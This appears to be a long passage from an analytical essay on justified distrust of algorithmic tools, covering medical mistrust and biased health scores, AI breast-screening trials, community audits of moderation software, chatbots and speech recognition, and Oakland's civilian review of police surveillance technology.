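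The economist Robert Kaestner rejects this result. In his Econ Journal Watch critique, *The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment*, he accepts that the Tuskegee study could plausibly have created mistrust. But after re-examining the data, he concludes that the result relies on unsupported theoretical assumptions and faulty methods, and that there is no credible evidence of an effect on mortality.

Alsan and Wanamaker had anticipated some objections. If worsening access to care for Black Southerners explained the results, for example, it should have affected Black women too. Their estimates were also larger than at least 92% of those they got by substituting other places for Tuskegee. The assumption about distance is harder to defend because the story was national news, and a man in Chicago could have been as shocked by it as a man in Alabama. In addition, the direct evidence on mistrust comes from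 a 1998 survey, 26 years after the disclosure.

A later study, described in the University of Georgia's *Study underlines role of past injustices in medical mistrust*, found slower COVID-19 vaccination among Black residents of counties within 750 miles of Tuskegee. This adds little evidence, because a circle that size includes Chicago and Washington and differs from the rest of the country in many ways besides its proximity to Tuskegee. The claim that the disclosure shortened lives is therefore plausible but unsettled. The distrust is warranted whatever the correct estimate is, because the abuse is documented.

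In *Is Trust Enough?*, an essay on COVID-19 vaccines, the philosopher Yolonda Wilson argues that the common question of why Black patients lack trust treats their attitude as the defect and draws attention away from the racism that produced it. If she is right, a hospital whose patients distrust its software should start by examining the software and its own conduct.

### A score that used cost as a stand-in for illness

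In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues published *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, a study of a commercial score that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The score was a statistical prediction based on insurance claims, and it did not use race as an input. The developer had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care, on the plausible assumption that sicker people cost more.

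The researchers compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile of the score automatically became candidates for the programme. At that score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. If the score had ranked Black and white patients who were equally sick the same, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those automatically identified, instead of 17.7%.

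This happened because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Suppose each chronic illness leads to $2,000 of care a year for a white patient and $1,600 for a Black patient. If patients qualify for extra help at a predicted cost of $8,000, a white patient with four illnesses qualifies, but a Black patient with four has a predicted cost of $6,400 and would need a fifth to qualify. These predictions are all correct, so an audit that compared predicted with actual costs would find no fault. Similarly, a model of foster care removals can accurately predict an agency's decisions and still be wrong about danger to children.

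Medical mistrust can make this error worse. Patients whom the health system has alienated may avoid doctors and so generate fewer bills. A score based on cost will then rate them as healthier than they are and direct help away from them. If distrust leads a white patient in the example to use a quarter less care, their four illnesses will cost $6,000, and they too will miss the threshold.

Like the Dutch students, patients could not see how the system treated other people, so they could hardly have complained about this fault. The researchers found it by comparing the score with a measure of health that did not depend on spending.

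These findings describe an old version of the score. Obermeyer's team worked with the developer on a version that predicted health as well as cost. This reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. In 2024 the US health department issued a rule requiring health providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to prevent discrimination by such tools. Neither change shows how many other scores still use cost or a similar substitute for need.

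### What mistrustful patients think of medical AI

Lee and Rich (2021), in *Who Is Included in Human Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether patients who distrust doctors would prefer a machine, in an online experiment with 187 Black and white Americans. Participants first answered questions about medical mistrust, such as whether doctors have the best interests of their ethnic group in mind. A week later, they imagined sending photographs of their skin to a cancer screening service. Some read that a dermatologist would examine the photographs, and others read that an AI would. They then rated their trust in the decision from 1 to 7.

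| Participants | Trust in dermatologist | Trust in AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low medical mistrust | 5.78 | 4.98 | 0.80 |
| High medical mistrust | 5.01 | 4.66 | 0.35 |

The difference was statistically significant only in the low-mistrust group. Lee and Rich's conclusion that people with high mistrust find AI and doctors equally trustworthy is too strong, because these participants still rated the dermatologist higher and the sample was too small to rule out a real preference. The published averages and standard errors also imply that chance alone would make the two groups' differences diverge this much about one time in five. The results suggest that medical mistrust lowers trust in doctors more than trust in AI, but does not lead people to prefer AI. If so, promising that a doctor will check the AI's work may do little to reassure the most mistrustful patients.

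Lee and Rich also interviewed 21 people, 15 of them Black. Six, three Black and three white, believed that AI could not be biased. Another six, all Black and with medium or high medical mistrust, raised the possibility of bias before the interviewers did. Some asked whether the system had been tested on dark skin. In this small group, medical mistrust led to a better technical question than confidence did. That distrust is specific enough for a developer to address by counting the images of dark skin and measuring the error rate on them.

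The interviewers then showed participants several descriptions of the same system. All the participants were reassured to read that it had learned from 129,450 images and performed as well as 21 dermatologists. Statements about fairness had mixed effects. One woman began to worry about bias only after reading an assurance that the developers had considered it. Most participants preferred a description that promised to prevent racial discrimination, but the man with the highest mistrust score called it "lip service" and wanted to see clinical trials that recruited Black patients.

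Baseman and colleagues interviewed 16 residents of two subsidised apartment buildings in a Southern US city, 15 of whom identified as Black or African. Most were in their sixties or seventies and had diabetes. Many believed that doctors and drug companies put money first, and several complained of rushed appointments. When asked to imagine an AI system for diabetes care, residents mostly said their trust would depend on the intentions of the people behind it. Two thought doctors who needed a computer's help were failing to use their training.

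The residents also disagreed with one another. One said neighbours had blamed doctors for two recent deaths even though neither person had gone to one. Another had given up all their prescribed pills, and took a doctor's later praise for their health as proof that stopping was right. Twelve of the 16 had seen a doctor in the previous two months, so mistrust had not kept most of them away. Several said being able to change doctors or decline a treatment made them less worried about going.

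For *Where is this coming from?* (2026), Balloli, Erickson and colleagues held four focus groups in and around Michigan with 24 people: clinicians, health workers such as doulas, and people who were pregnant or had recently given birth. The groups discussed a tool that would match questions about pregnancy to documents that clinicians had checked, or decline to answer. Participants largely supported the idea, but they wanted to know who had checked an answer and when, and what would happen if it was wrong. Some feared that asking a question might get them reported to child protective services. Balloli and colleagues conclude that trustworthiness must be "inspectable and not asserted".

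All these studies were about imagined or proposed tools, and the two from 2026 had only 40 participants in total. The studies therefore cannot show how many patients would refuse a real tool. But they suggest that patients who mistrust medicine respond to evidence, which gives some support to the view that distrust is a perception problem.

### What refusing a useful tool could cost

The perception-problem view is more persuasive in medicine than in welfare or policing. An honest claimant gains nothing from a fraud model, but a diagnostic tool may save the life of a patient who distrusts it. If trials show that the tool works, and the patient's distrust comes from unrelated events, the patient is missing information that would help them. It would be callous not to explain the results to them just because their distrust is understandable.

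Satta and Davidson, in *Pernicious Epistemically Justified Distrust and Public Health Skepticism*, describe how reasonable distrust can harm the person who holds it. They invent the example of Lisa, a 34-year-old Black woman in North Carolina. Doctors sterilised her aunt without consent, and Lisa, who wants children, avoids gynaecologists because she fears they will do the same to her. She has cervical cancer that regular visits would probably have caught in time. What she knows justifies her distrust, but that distrust lets the cancer spread, so the doctors who wronged her aunt have harmed Lisa too.

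Satta and Davidson agree with Wilson about who is at fault, and they say the medical profession should repair the damage by publicly acknowledging what it did, showing how its practices have changed, and supporting people from the communities it harmed who want health careers. But Lisa needs a diagnosis long before any of this is likely to change her mind. A clinic could help her sooner by offering a service that avoids what she fears, such as a screening test that uses a sample she collects herself.

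Breast screening offers a test of what patients could lose through distrust of AI. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found the strongest evidence of benefit from AI in breast screening and colonoscopy. In European programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to this standard method or to screening with AI. The AI marked suspicious areas and sorted mammograms by risk, so that one radiologist read the low-risk ones and two read the high-risk ones.

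The counts below come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening.

| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
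| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Per 10,000 women, screening found 64 cancers with AI and 50 without it. False alarms were about equally common in both groups, at roughly 1.5%. If 10,000 women had refused the AI and had two radiologists read their scans instead, about 14 of them would have missed an earlier diagnosis.

That harm is real, but it is smaller than the headline percentages make it look. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have made cancer equally likely in both groups, so most of the extra cancers probably had counterparts in the other group that were still undetected after two years. Radiologists may find some of those at the next screening, when treatment could be harder, and others might never have caused harm. The improvement was in invasive cancers, so it is less likely that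 all of the undetected ones were harmless.

ecancer's article says that AI reduced interval cancers by 12%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. Nor did the trial measure deaths. It is therefore strong evidence that AI helps radiologists find more cancers without more false alarms, and weaker evidence that a woman who refuses it will be worse off.

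If those 10,000 women skipped screening altogether, they would lose the chance of all 64 early diagnoses, compared with 14 if they refused only the AI. The greatest danger of distrust is that a woman who objects to the software, or to the hospital, will not come for screening.

### Whether a good average applies to everyone

A Black woman in Sweden might reasonably ask whether the AI works as well for women like her. The trial cannot show whether it does because, according to ecancer, the researchers did not collect information on race or ethnicity. They did find that the improvement was consistent across ages and levels of breast density. This is useful if a group's cancers are hard to see because of density, but it does not replace results for the group itself.

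A small group's results can be poor without affecting the average much. Suppose 20 of the 420 women with cancer in the AI group belonged to one minority, and screening found 12 of their cancers, or 60%. If it found 326 of the other 400, or 81.5%, the overall rate would still be 80.5%. Even if the researchers had recorded ethnicity, 20 cases would have been too few to show whether screening worked less well for the minority, since the minority's true rate could have been anywhere from about 36% to 81%.

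A tool's average results are more reassuring when it has no obvious way to fail a particular group. Mammography has some advantages here. The images show breast tissue, so skin colour matters less than in a photograph of a mole. The AI learned from more than 200,000 examinations in over ten countries, and the trial judged it against diagnosed cancers, a much better measure of illness than medical bills. Average results are less reassuring when the tool depends on something that differs between groups, such as skin colour or access to care. Baseman and colleagues cite evidence that software for recognising diabetic foot ulcers performs worse on people of colour, so their participants would have good reason to ask for separate results for each group before relying on it.

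A patient deciding whether to accept a tool also needs to know how it compares with the care they would otherwise get, not whether it is equally accurate for every group. If AI-supported screening found 75% of cancers in one group and 82% in another, the first group would have a legitimate complaint. But if two radiologists alone would have found only 65% of that group's cancers, its members would still be worse off refusing the tool.

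The best available results by ethnicity concern a different system, made by Google. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested it on stored mammograms from 115,973 women in five British screening services. When cancers that emerged over the next 39 months were included, the AI detected 54.1% of cancers and the first human reader detected 43.7%. The researchers, many of whom work for Google, found no systematic differences by ethnicity or neighbourhood deprivation.

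For two groups of women, the results did not meet the study's standard for showing that the AI was no worse than the human reader. Among women in the first of ten deprivation bands, the AI seemed better, but the estimate was very uncertain. Among women of mixed ethnicity, the AI's detection rate was 4.8 percentage points lower, but that group had only 21 cancers, so the difference amounts to one missed cancer and is not evidence of either bias or fairness.

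Kelly and colleagues estimate that a reliable comparison needs 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each group, which they say would take 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. The true number is probably higher, roughly 19,000 to 25,000, because screening found about eight cancers per 1,000 women in their data.

They also left out women who had neither a later screening nor a cancer diagnosis, because nobody could confirm that they were free of cancer. They acknowledge that this may have excluded underserved women who could not attend regularly. The same rule would also exclude women who stopped coming because they distrusted the service, so the people with the most doubts about a tool may be missing from the evidence meant to reassure them.

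### What a hospital should do

When patients reasonably distrust a useful tool, the hospital should first test it on its own patients, because good results from elsewhere may not carry over. When Kelly and colleagues ran Google's system alongside normal care at two London services, it initially flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women for recall, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. The researchers had set the threshold using images from about eight years earlier, and had to adjust it. The mistake harmed no patients because the system's output did not affect anyone's care during the trial.

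Few hospitals can test every group on their own. If a service screens 20,000 women a year and 5% of them belong to a particular minority, it will need about 19 years to reach even the lower number of examinations for that group. Hospitals that use the same system should therefore pool their results and record ethnicity consistently. Kelly and colleagues found that British services do not record it consistently. Some patients may be reluctant to give this information to an institution they distrust, so hospitals should explain what it is for and who can see it.

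The hospital should then publish the results for each group, with the number of cancers behind each percentage and a comparison with the care patients would get without the tool. If a group is too small for a conclusion, the hospital should say so. It should also name who checked the system and when, and tell patients how to report a mistake. This would answer many of the questions that participants in Michigan asked, and anyone who suspects "lip service" would have figures to examine.

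Finally, the hospital should let patients choose care without the tool where it can do so safely. At the detection rates in the Swedish trial, a woman who would otherwise have stayed away gains a 50 in 10,000 chance of an early diagnosis if two radiologists read her scan instead. If she would otherwise have accepted the AI, her chance falls by 14 in 10,000. The hospital therefore finds more cancers overall by offering the choice if more than about 22% of the women who take it would otherwise have stayed away.

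It need not take much of radiologists' time either. In an earlier analysis of the Swedish trial, AI reduced their reading work by 44%. If one woman in twenty asked for two radiologists instead, the saving would still be about 42%. Demand might be lower than that. Only 43 women opted out of the London trial run, which covered almost 11,000 examinations, although women there had less reason to object because the AI did not influence their care.

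## Audits of language and speech systems run by affected communities

Affected communities can test many language and speech systems without waiting for officials or outside specialists. Someone who suspects that a chatbot misrepresents their culture can ask it a question, read the answer and try again with different wording. The Dutch students whom DUO investigated, by contrast, could not see how it had treated anyone else. In most published audits of this kind, however, researchers designed the test and community members supplied examples and judgements, so calling them "community-run" sometimes overstates the community's role.

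### IndieLabel and Perspective API

Perspective API was an early target of these audits. The program, from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, scores how "toxic" a comment is, and publishers such as the New York Times have used it to moderate readers' comments. In *End-User Audits*, Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022) argued that specialists test only for problems they think of. The researchers built a web tool, IndieLabel, and 17 people without technical training used it to audit Perspective.

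Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) describes how each participant first rated about 20 comments on a five-point scale. IndieLabel used these ratings to predict how that person would rate a much larger set, and showed where Perspective's scores differed from the predictions. The participant could then choose a topic, read the comments where the two differed, and write a report for the developer. An audit took about half an hour. Reading the comments was essential because some of the differences would have come from wrong predictions of the participant's opinion.

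The participants found problems that experts had already reported, and two that experts had largely overlooked. Perspective was too lenient on veiled hate and too harsh on reclaimed slurs, which are insults that some members of the targeted group now use among themselves. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) cites two papers from 2021 that had already reported the problem with slurs, but the participants, who had no training in audits, found it from their own experience.

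### From a suspicion to a test

Testing a community's suspicion starts with stating the feared harm precisely enough that a result could contradict it. "Moderation software is against us" is too vague. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) examined a narrower fear, that software treats reclaimed slurs as hateful even when members of the targeted group use them in ways their own community accepts.

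The next step is to write prompts or collect examples. Chance and colleagues gathered about 12,000 posts from X, added some from existing datasets, and selected 100 for each of three words: the n-word, the anti-gay f-word and the b-word. They chose posts that another classifier had rated either highly toxic or not toxic. This gave them clear cases of both kinds but not a representative sample of ordinary posts, so the results cannot show how often the problem occurs on X.

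Then the community has to decide what counts as failure. For each word, six to nine members of the group it targets read the posts. They said whether they would want a moderation system to report each post as hate speech, first assuming the author belonged to the group and then assuming the author did not.

The fourth step is to compare groups or versions, in this case the two imagined authors. Chance and colleagues compared Perspective's "identity attack" score for a post, which runs from 0 to 1, with the share of annotators who would report that post. If one annotator in six would report a post that Perspective scored at 0.70, the gap is 0.70 − 0.17 = 0.53. The table gives the average size of the gap, regardless of which number is higher.

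| Word | Author belongs to the group | Author does not |
|---|---|---|
| n-word | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| f-word | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| b-word | 0.18 | 0.22 |

For the n-word, Perspective's scores were much closer to what Black annotators wanted for posts by outsiders than to what they wanted for posts by Black authors. Every post containing the word scored at least 0.40. For the f-word, the scores were about equally far from what annotators wanted in both cases. One f-word post that Perspective scored far too high used the word as British slang for a cigarette. The test therefore clearly supports the fear for one of the three words.

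The n-word result also shows why retraining would not be enough. Perspective scores only the text, so it must give a post the same score whoever wrote it. The two gaps differ by 0.28, so the share of annotators who would report a post changed by at least 28 percentage points on average when they imagined a different author. No single score can match both sets of answers. Software could do better if it had information about who wrote a post, but many users would not want a platform to infer their race.

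The last step is to report the result, along with the examples, the number of judges, how much they disagreed and the date of the test. The date matters because developers change their systems. Jigsaw, for example, retrained Perspective without publishing a record of the changes. Hartmann and colleagues describe a case in which researchers rescored an older set of prompts and found that about 10,000 had changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 from non-toxic to toxic. A community that repeated its audit after such a change might wrongly conclude that its complaint had worked.

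Chance and colleagues go slightly too far when they conclude that their results validate Black users' reports of suppression. Each publisher decided what to do with the scores, and the study did not examine which posts were removed. The size of the gaps is also hard to interpret because, as Hartmann and colleagues point out, Perspective's scores do not correspond to the share of people who would object. The difference between the two imagined authors is more informative than either gap alone.

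### When a community disagrees

The annotators often disagreed with one another. Chance and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 when agreement is no better than chance. Alpha was between 0.17 and 0.20 on whether to report posts by group members and −0.06 for n-word posts by outsiders.

However, a low alpha can exaggerate disagreement. If each annotator would report a random 95% of posts, any two would agree about 90% of the time, but alpha would be close to 0. This may partly explain the result for outsiders' use of the n-word. It is less likely to explain the low agreement on the other questions, and interviews with seven of the annotators suggested that people's personal histories with a word affected how they read it.

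With only six judges, one changed answer moves a post's result by 17 percentage points. The judges were also unusual, because Chance and colleagues recruited them through networks for Black, queer and female AI researchers. Of the 54 people who applied, 21 finished. Six other people might well have judged the posts differently, so a developer should not treat these answers as a community's official position.

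An audit is still useful when its participants disagree. Some of the IndieLabel participants objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when someone used it as an insult, and others thought it had no place in their community at all. A moderation system has to take some position on this. A report that includes both views lets the developer choose knowingly, while a majority vote would hide that there was a choice to make.

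### Teachers in Hawai‘i

Public schools in Hawai‘i have had to teach Hawaiian language and culture since 1987, and many of their teachers now use chatbots to prepare lessons. For *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), Zhao, Cha and colleagues held four one-hour workshops in March 2025 with 22 educators at two elementary schools on O‘ahu. The educators discussed their experience with AI, examined outputs from ChatGPT and Gemini, and sketched tools for finding bad ones.

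Half of the teachers had already seen AI outputs that conflicted with the history or perspectives they wanted to teach. They worried about false information, shallow depictions of Hawaiian culture, Western accounts of history, pictures that left out the islands' diversity, and a tendency to show the culture as a thing of the past. One teacher's class had just read a traditional story about Māui, so the teacher noticed that ChatGPT had confused it with another. An outsider checking for fluent, plausible prose would probably have missed the error.

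One of the outputs was a maths puzzle for ten-year-olds in Honolulu about children picking pineapples. Many teachers found it offensive because pineapple plantations played a part in the colonisation of Hawai‘i, and they would have preferred a puzzle about taro. The study does not mention that the puzzle also lacks a whole-number answer. Leilani picks twice as many pineapples as Kai, Malia picks four more than Leilani, and together the three pick 28, so Kai must have picked 4.8. A standard maths test would catch this error, which the teachers' discussion missed, but would not detect that the pineapples were offensive.

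The teachers also wanted tools that would show whose perspective an answer gave and let them flag bad answers for pupils. Some wanted to trace who had written a source and who had taught that person. A Hawaiian proverb can have several legitimate interpretations, so it makes little sense to check an answer against a single correct one, but a teacher can judge whether the answer comes from someone worth trusting.

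This design study did not systematically test the chatbots. The researchers chose the outputs to start a discussion, so the puzzle shows that a chatbot could produce stereotypes, but not how often it did. To measure how often, the teachers could request 400 puzzles for Honolulu and 400 for a city elsewhere and count the stereotypes in each set. If 30% of the Honolulu puzzles had pineapples, the margin of error would be about 4.5 percentage points.

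That margin depends on the number of puzzles, not the number of teachers. A small group can therefore measure a chatbot's behaviour quite precisely, but not its community's opinion nearly as well. If 60% of 22 teachers objected to the pineapples, the margin would be about 20 points even if they were a random sample. These teachers had volunteered to stay after school, so the group may underrepresent colleagues who dislike AI.

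Some of the teachers did not consider the puzzle biased. Many teachers in Hawai‘i recently moved there from the mainland, and those in one workshop had never heard of the traditional bamboo stamp in one of the pictures. A simple vote could let newcomers overrule the people who know most. Zhao and colleagues suggest giving experienced community members more say, which is sensible but requires someone to decide who qualifies. The workshops disagreed about who should be in charge. One favoured state education officials, another wanted no government involvement, and a third preferred to leave it to each school.

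### Students' conversations with ChatGPT

*MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) tested a deployed system. For two weeks, 26 students at a university in the north-eastern United States used ChatGPT as usual and submitted conversations through a browser extension. They rated their satisfaction with each conversation from 1 to 5 and could add notes on what they had wanted and how it had gone. They sent 206 reports, of which 194 had a usable transcript. Two of the researchers counted a conversation as a failure only if the student's notes or rating indicated that it had not met their goal.

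The average rating was 4.19, but 45 conversations, or 23%, failed. The most common fault was that ChatGPT misunderstood the request. The students reported factual errors in only seven conversations, surely an undercount, since they could report only the errors they noticed. One student sent 16 follow-up messages, rated the conversation 4 out of 5, and noted that about a tenth of the content was inaccurate. A reviewer with only the rating or only the transcript would not have seen a problem.

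Conversations with follow-up messages failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% for those with a single exchange. The extra messages probably did not cause the failures, since people have more reason to write again when the first answer is bad. A company that took long conversations as a sign of satisfied users could easily misread its data.

The 23% applies only to conversations that students thought worth reporting, so it is not ChatGPT's overall failure rate. Ojewale and colleagues suggest also collecting a random sample of conversations, with users' permission, to show how much the two rates differ. They acknowledge that they wrote the form's questions themselves. The pilot shows that the method is workable. Because the students were not a group that institutions had particularly harmed, it does not show what a more distrustful community would find.

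### Audits by queer participants

*Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) describes a 90-minute workshop session at the machine-learning conference EurIPS 2025. Sixteen queer participants in four groups examined four kinds of system: a therapy chatbot for queer youth, a free chatbot that sells personalised advertising, a filter for sexually explicit images, and the work of labelling hateful content to train such filters. They had 30 minutes to fill in a worksheet about harms from what a system produces, the behaviour it encourages, the contacts it creates or breaks, and the terms it imposes on people.

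The participants pointed out that a chatbot trained on therapists' transcripts could learn the old idea that queerness is an illness, and that an advertiser could offer "conversion therapy" to someone who had just come out to a chatbot. They also recognised that a chatbot may be worth its risks for a young person who cannot safely see a therapist. In all four cases they traced the harms to how developers had defined the problem and collected the data.

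These hypotheses are plausible but untested. The participants assessed descriptions of systems, not actual products, and the study did not compare their answers with an expert audit. Pranav and colleagues admit that it therefore cannot show that communities find harms that technical audits miss. They also note that the shared worksheet may have led the groups to similar conclusions. The participants all had backgrounds in AI, which makes their agreement about data and problem definitions less surprising.

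The session would be most useful as the first step of a longer audit. A group worried about conversion therapy could open matched accounts on a real chatbot, mention coming out in half of them, and count the advertisements that follow.

### How giving up on speech recognition hides its errors

People who have stopped using a system are missing from most of these studies. This is a particular problem in speech recognition, where developers learn partly from users' corrections. Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues (2026), in *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition*, describe a loop in which people give up on a system that often misunderstands them. The developer then gets less of their speech and fewer of their corrections, the system serves them worse, and their mistrust grows.

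Suppose, using invented figures, that two groups of 1,000 people use a system, and each person makes ten requests a week. The system gets 5% of the first group's requests wrong and 20% of the second group's, and users correct half of all errors. Each week, the developer receives 250 corrections from the first group and 1,000 from the second, which is a clear sign of a problem. If 90% of the second group then stop using the system, their corrections fall to 100, and most corrections now come from the group that the system serves well. The overall error rate also falls from 12.5% to 6.4% without any improvement to the software.

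Cunningham and colleagues argue that this loop exists but do not measure it, and people have other reasons to leave. Communities that have been surveilled may avoid a voice assistant because it is always listening, even if it understands them perfectly. A fall in use is therefore a reason to investigate, but not proof of errors. An auditor should ask people why they stopped using the system and test it on their speech, instead of relying on its logs.

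The choice of measure can also hide errors. Word error rate, the usual measure, counts every wrong word equally. If a system drops one word from "I do not take aspirin", the error rate is 20% whether the missing word is "I" or "not". Yoruba uses high, mid and low tones to distinguish words, and word error rate may not capture tone errors properly. Cunningham and colleagues propose that fluent speakers label which errors change the meaning, and that community evaluators settle disagreements and record their reasons.

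Such a test needs recordings, and distrust makes these hard to get. *Towards participatory speech dataset curation* (Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues, 2026) cites interviews in which transgender and nonbinary users of voice assistants said they deeply distrusted the developers and were uncomfortable being visible to them. It also cites a comparison of speech models that had only 8 to 86 speakers per language in its "other" gender category. No model did best for that category, but there were too few speakers for a firm conclusion.

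Some speakers have good reason to refuse to contribute recordings, since a recording labelled with the speaker's gender can reveal that someone is transgender. But control over the data can make people more willing to contribute. In StammerTalk, a project started by researchers who stutter, community members helped design a collection of stuttered speech and argued for making it public.

### Pay, pressure and internal data

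The studies paid participants unevenly for their work. The teachers in Hawai‘i each received a $40 gift card for an hour. The annotators who judged the slurs received $45 for answering up to seven questions about each of 100 posts. The students in the ChatGPT study entered a raffle for six $50 cards, so at least 20 of the 26 got nothing. Low pay is unfair to people documenting a company's mistakes, and it also distorts the results, because those who can afford to work for little are more likely to take part.

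For *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025) consulted five Indian civil-society organisations about health questions, then paid 15 people to write questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam and to rate three language models' answers. The workers received 10 rupees per question and 20 per rating. All of them already used chatbots regularly, so even this careful design left out people who had given up on chatbots.

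Developers can ignore a community's audit, however careful it is. Michelle Lam, who led the IndieLabel research, told Stanford HAI that an audit without the company's cooperation has to rely on public pressure. That pressure is sometimes enough. According to *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), companies improved their face analysis software after an audit publicly named them. Jigsaw is closing Perspective at the end of 2026, so its critics will soon be unable to get it corrected. The teachers in Hawai‘i depended less on developers' responses, because they mostly wanted to decide whether to use an output in class, or whether to use AI at all.

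Even if every company replied, outside audits would have other limits. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that researchers could measure Perspective's disparities but not explain them, because Jigsaw had not documented who labelled its training data or how. An outsider can show that a harmless post gets a high score, but needs the developer's records to find out whether the cause was the labels, the choice of posts or a later change to the model. Auditors also need internal data to detect unequal treatment that users cannot see, such as a platform removing some people's posts while leaving up similar posts by others.

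Communities are better placed than the experts who write benchmarks to decide which situations a test should include, what counts as a failure, and whether an answer is usable in their lives. Automated scoring is a poor substitute for their judgment. When Hamna and colleagues had language models rate the same answers the Indian workers had rated, the models' scores were very consistent but bunched together, while the workers were more sensitive to wording, omissions and small factual differences. Experts are better placed to draw a representative sample and estimate how often a failure occurs. In the Hawaiian example, teachers could decide which stereotypes to count and specialists could count them in thousands of outputs, but only the developer could find out why the model keeps producing pineapples.

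## Rules that make authorities act on distrust

Like developers, officials can disregard advice from the people affected, as Amsterdam did when the Participation Council told it to stop work on Smart Check. Some laws make this harder. Oakland, California, requires its police to submit surveillance tools to a commission of residents, and the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to complain about AI systems. Both laws require officials to receive objections, but neither specifies when objections must lead to an audit.

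### How Oakland reviews police technology

Oakland created its Privacy Advisory Commission in December 2015. The commission drafted the city's surveillance law over six monthly meetings and a public hearing (City of Oakland, 2017), and the council adopted it in 2018. The preamble to Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Adding Chapter 9.64 to the Oakland Municipal Code* (2018) acknowledges that governments have long used surveillance to intimidate and oppress certain communities, so the law treats distrust of police technology as reasonable.

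Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) sets out the procedure for licence plate readers, gunshot detectors, body cameras and similar tools, whether or not they use AI. City staff must notify the commission's chair before they apply for funding or invite proposals for a new tool. They must then submit an impact report and a use policy, both public.

The impact report explains how the tool works, where police would use it and what it would cost. It must assess whether the tool could discriminate, including through a biased algorithm, and describe any known failures elsewhere. Staff must also list the alternatives they considered and explain why each is inadequate. The use policy, which is legally enforceable, states who may search the data, how long police may keep it, who else may have it and how someone will check that police follow the rules.

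The commission recommends that the council adopt, modify or reject the policy. If it makes no recommendation within 90 days, staff can take the policy to the council without one. The council makes the final decision at a public meeting. To approve a tool, it must consider the commission's advice and then determine that the benefits outweigh the costs, that the proposal protects civil rights, and that no cheaper or less intrusive alternative would work as well. The council can reach its own conclusions on all three, even if the commission disagrees.

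Police must also report on each tool every year, and the commission can recommend that they stop using it. If the council withdraws its finding that the tool's benefits outweigh its costs, police must stop using it. Anyone can sue the city over a violation, whether or not the commission or council acts. People whose data police have misused can recover at least $1,000.

The commission still had its advisory powers in 2026. The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026) for April included the option of recommending that use of a tool end. Its *Special Meeting Agenda* (2026) shows that members were due to advise in September on whether the council should accept a police policy on extracting data from vehicles.

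### What became of the commission's advice

The commission has had most success with outright bans. CityLab (2019) credited its work with bringing Oakland close to becoming one of the first US cities to ban face recognition. Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *PAC July 2 Special Meeting Packet* (2020) lists proposed bans on other biometric surveillance and on predictive policing, which forecasts where crime will happen or who will commit it. The 2021 amendment included both. The council reasoned that arrest data can reflect racist policing, so predictions based on it can send police back to minority neighbourhoods. Allegheny County's critics similarly argue that records of removals reflect the agency's own suspicions.

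The commission had less influence over licence plate readers. In 2025 the police wanted to expand a network of nearly 300 Flock Safety cameras, which photograph passing vehicles and make their plates searchable. The plan would also have let police connect private cameras. The commission voted 4–2 against the policy, according to Briefly's *Oakland privacy commission doesn't want Flock surveillance system expanded*. One fear was that the data would help immigration enforcement, since police in other states had used Flock for immigration searches. In a comment to the City of Oakland, a resident cited the commission's vote and argued that any contract would create infrastructure for federal agents to exploit.

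In December 2025 the council approved the plan by seven votes to one, as Local News Matters' *Oakland City Council votes to expand police camera network* (2025) reports. Kurrant's *Oakland approves $2.25 million contract for citywide AI-powered cameras* adds that the two-year deal required police to seek bids from other suppliers. This requirement may have addressed some doubts about the company, but changing suppliers would not by itself stop police from sharing the data.

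Yet the city had not signed the contract in August 2026. A local reporter interviewed for Oakland Review of Books' *What’s with Oakland’s Flock contract?* (2026) had confirmed this with the police. The existing cameras kept running, but the additions had not arrived. The reporter did not know why the city had not signed, but mentioned speculation that it was waiting for the outcome of a lawsuit. The delay is therefore not evidence that the commission's advice worked.

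The commission's position is also hard to interpret. In June it voted 5–0 that the benefits of the plate readers outweighed their costs and that civil rights were safe, according to the draft minutes in Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026) for July. The cameras had recorded about 638 million plates in 2025, or 1.7 million a day. Only three of the five who voted were among the seven members named in Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Regular Meeting Agenda* (2025). New members may explain the change, but one vote was also about an expansion and the other about the existing system.

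Four weeks later, the commission was due to hear allegations that two regional intelligence networks had accessed Flock data in violation of state law. In June, police had assured members that they verify everyone who requests data and accept no bulk requests. If the allegations are true, that assurance did not address the problem, because checking requests does not stop people who can get the data without making one. A commission that relies on police to describe their own safeguards needs someone to test whether those safeguards work.

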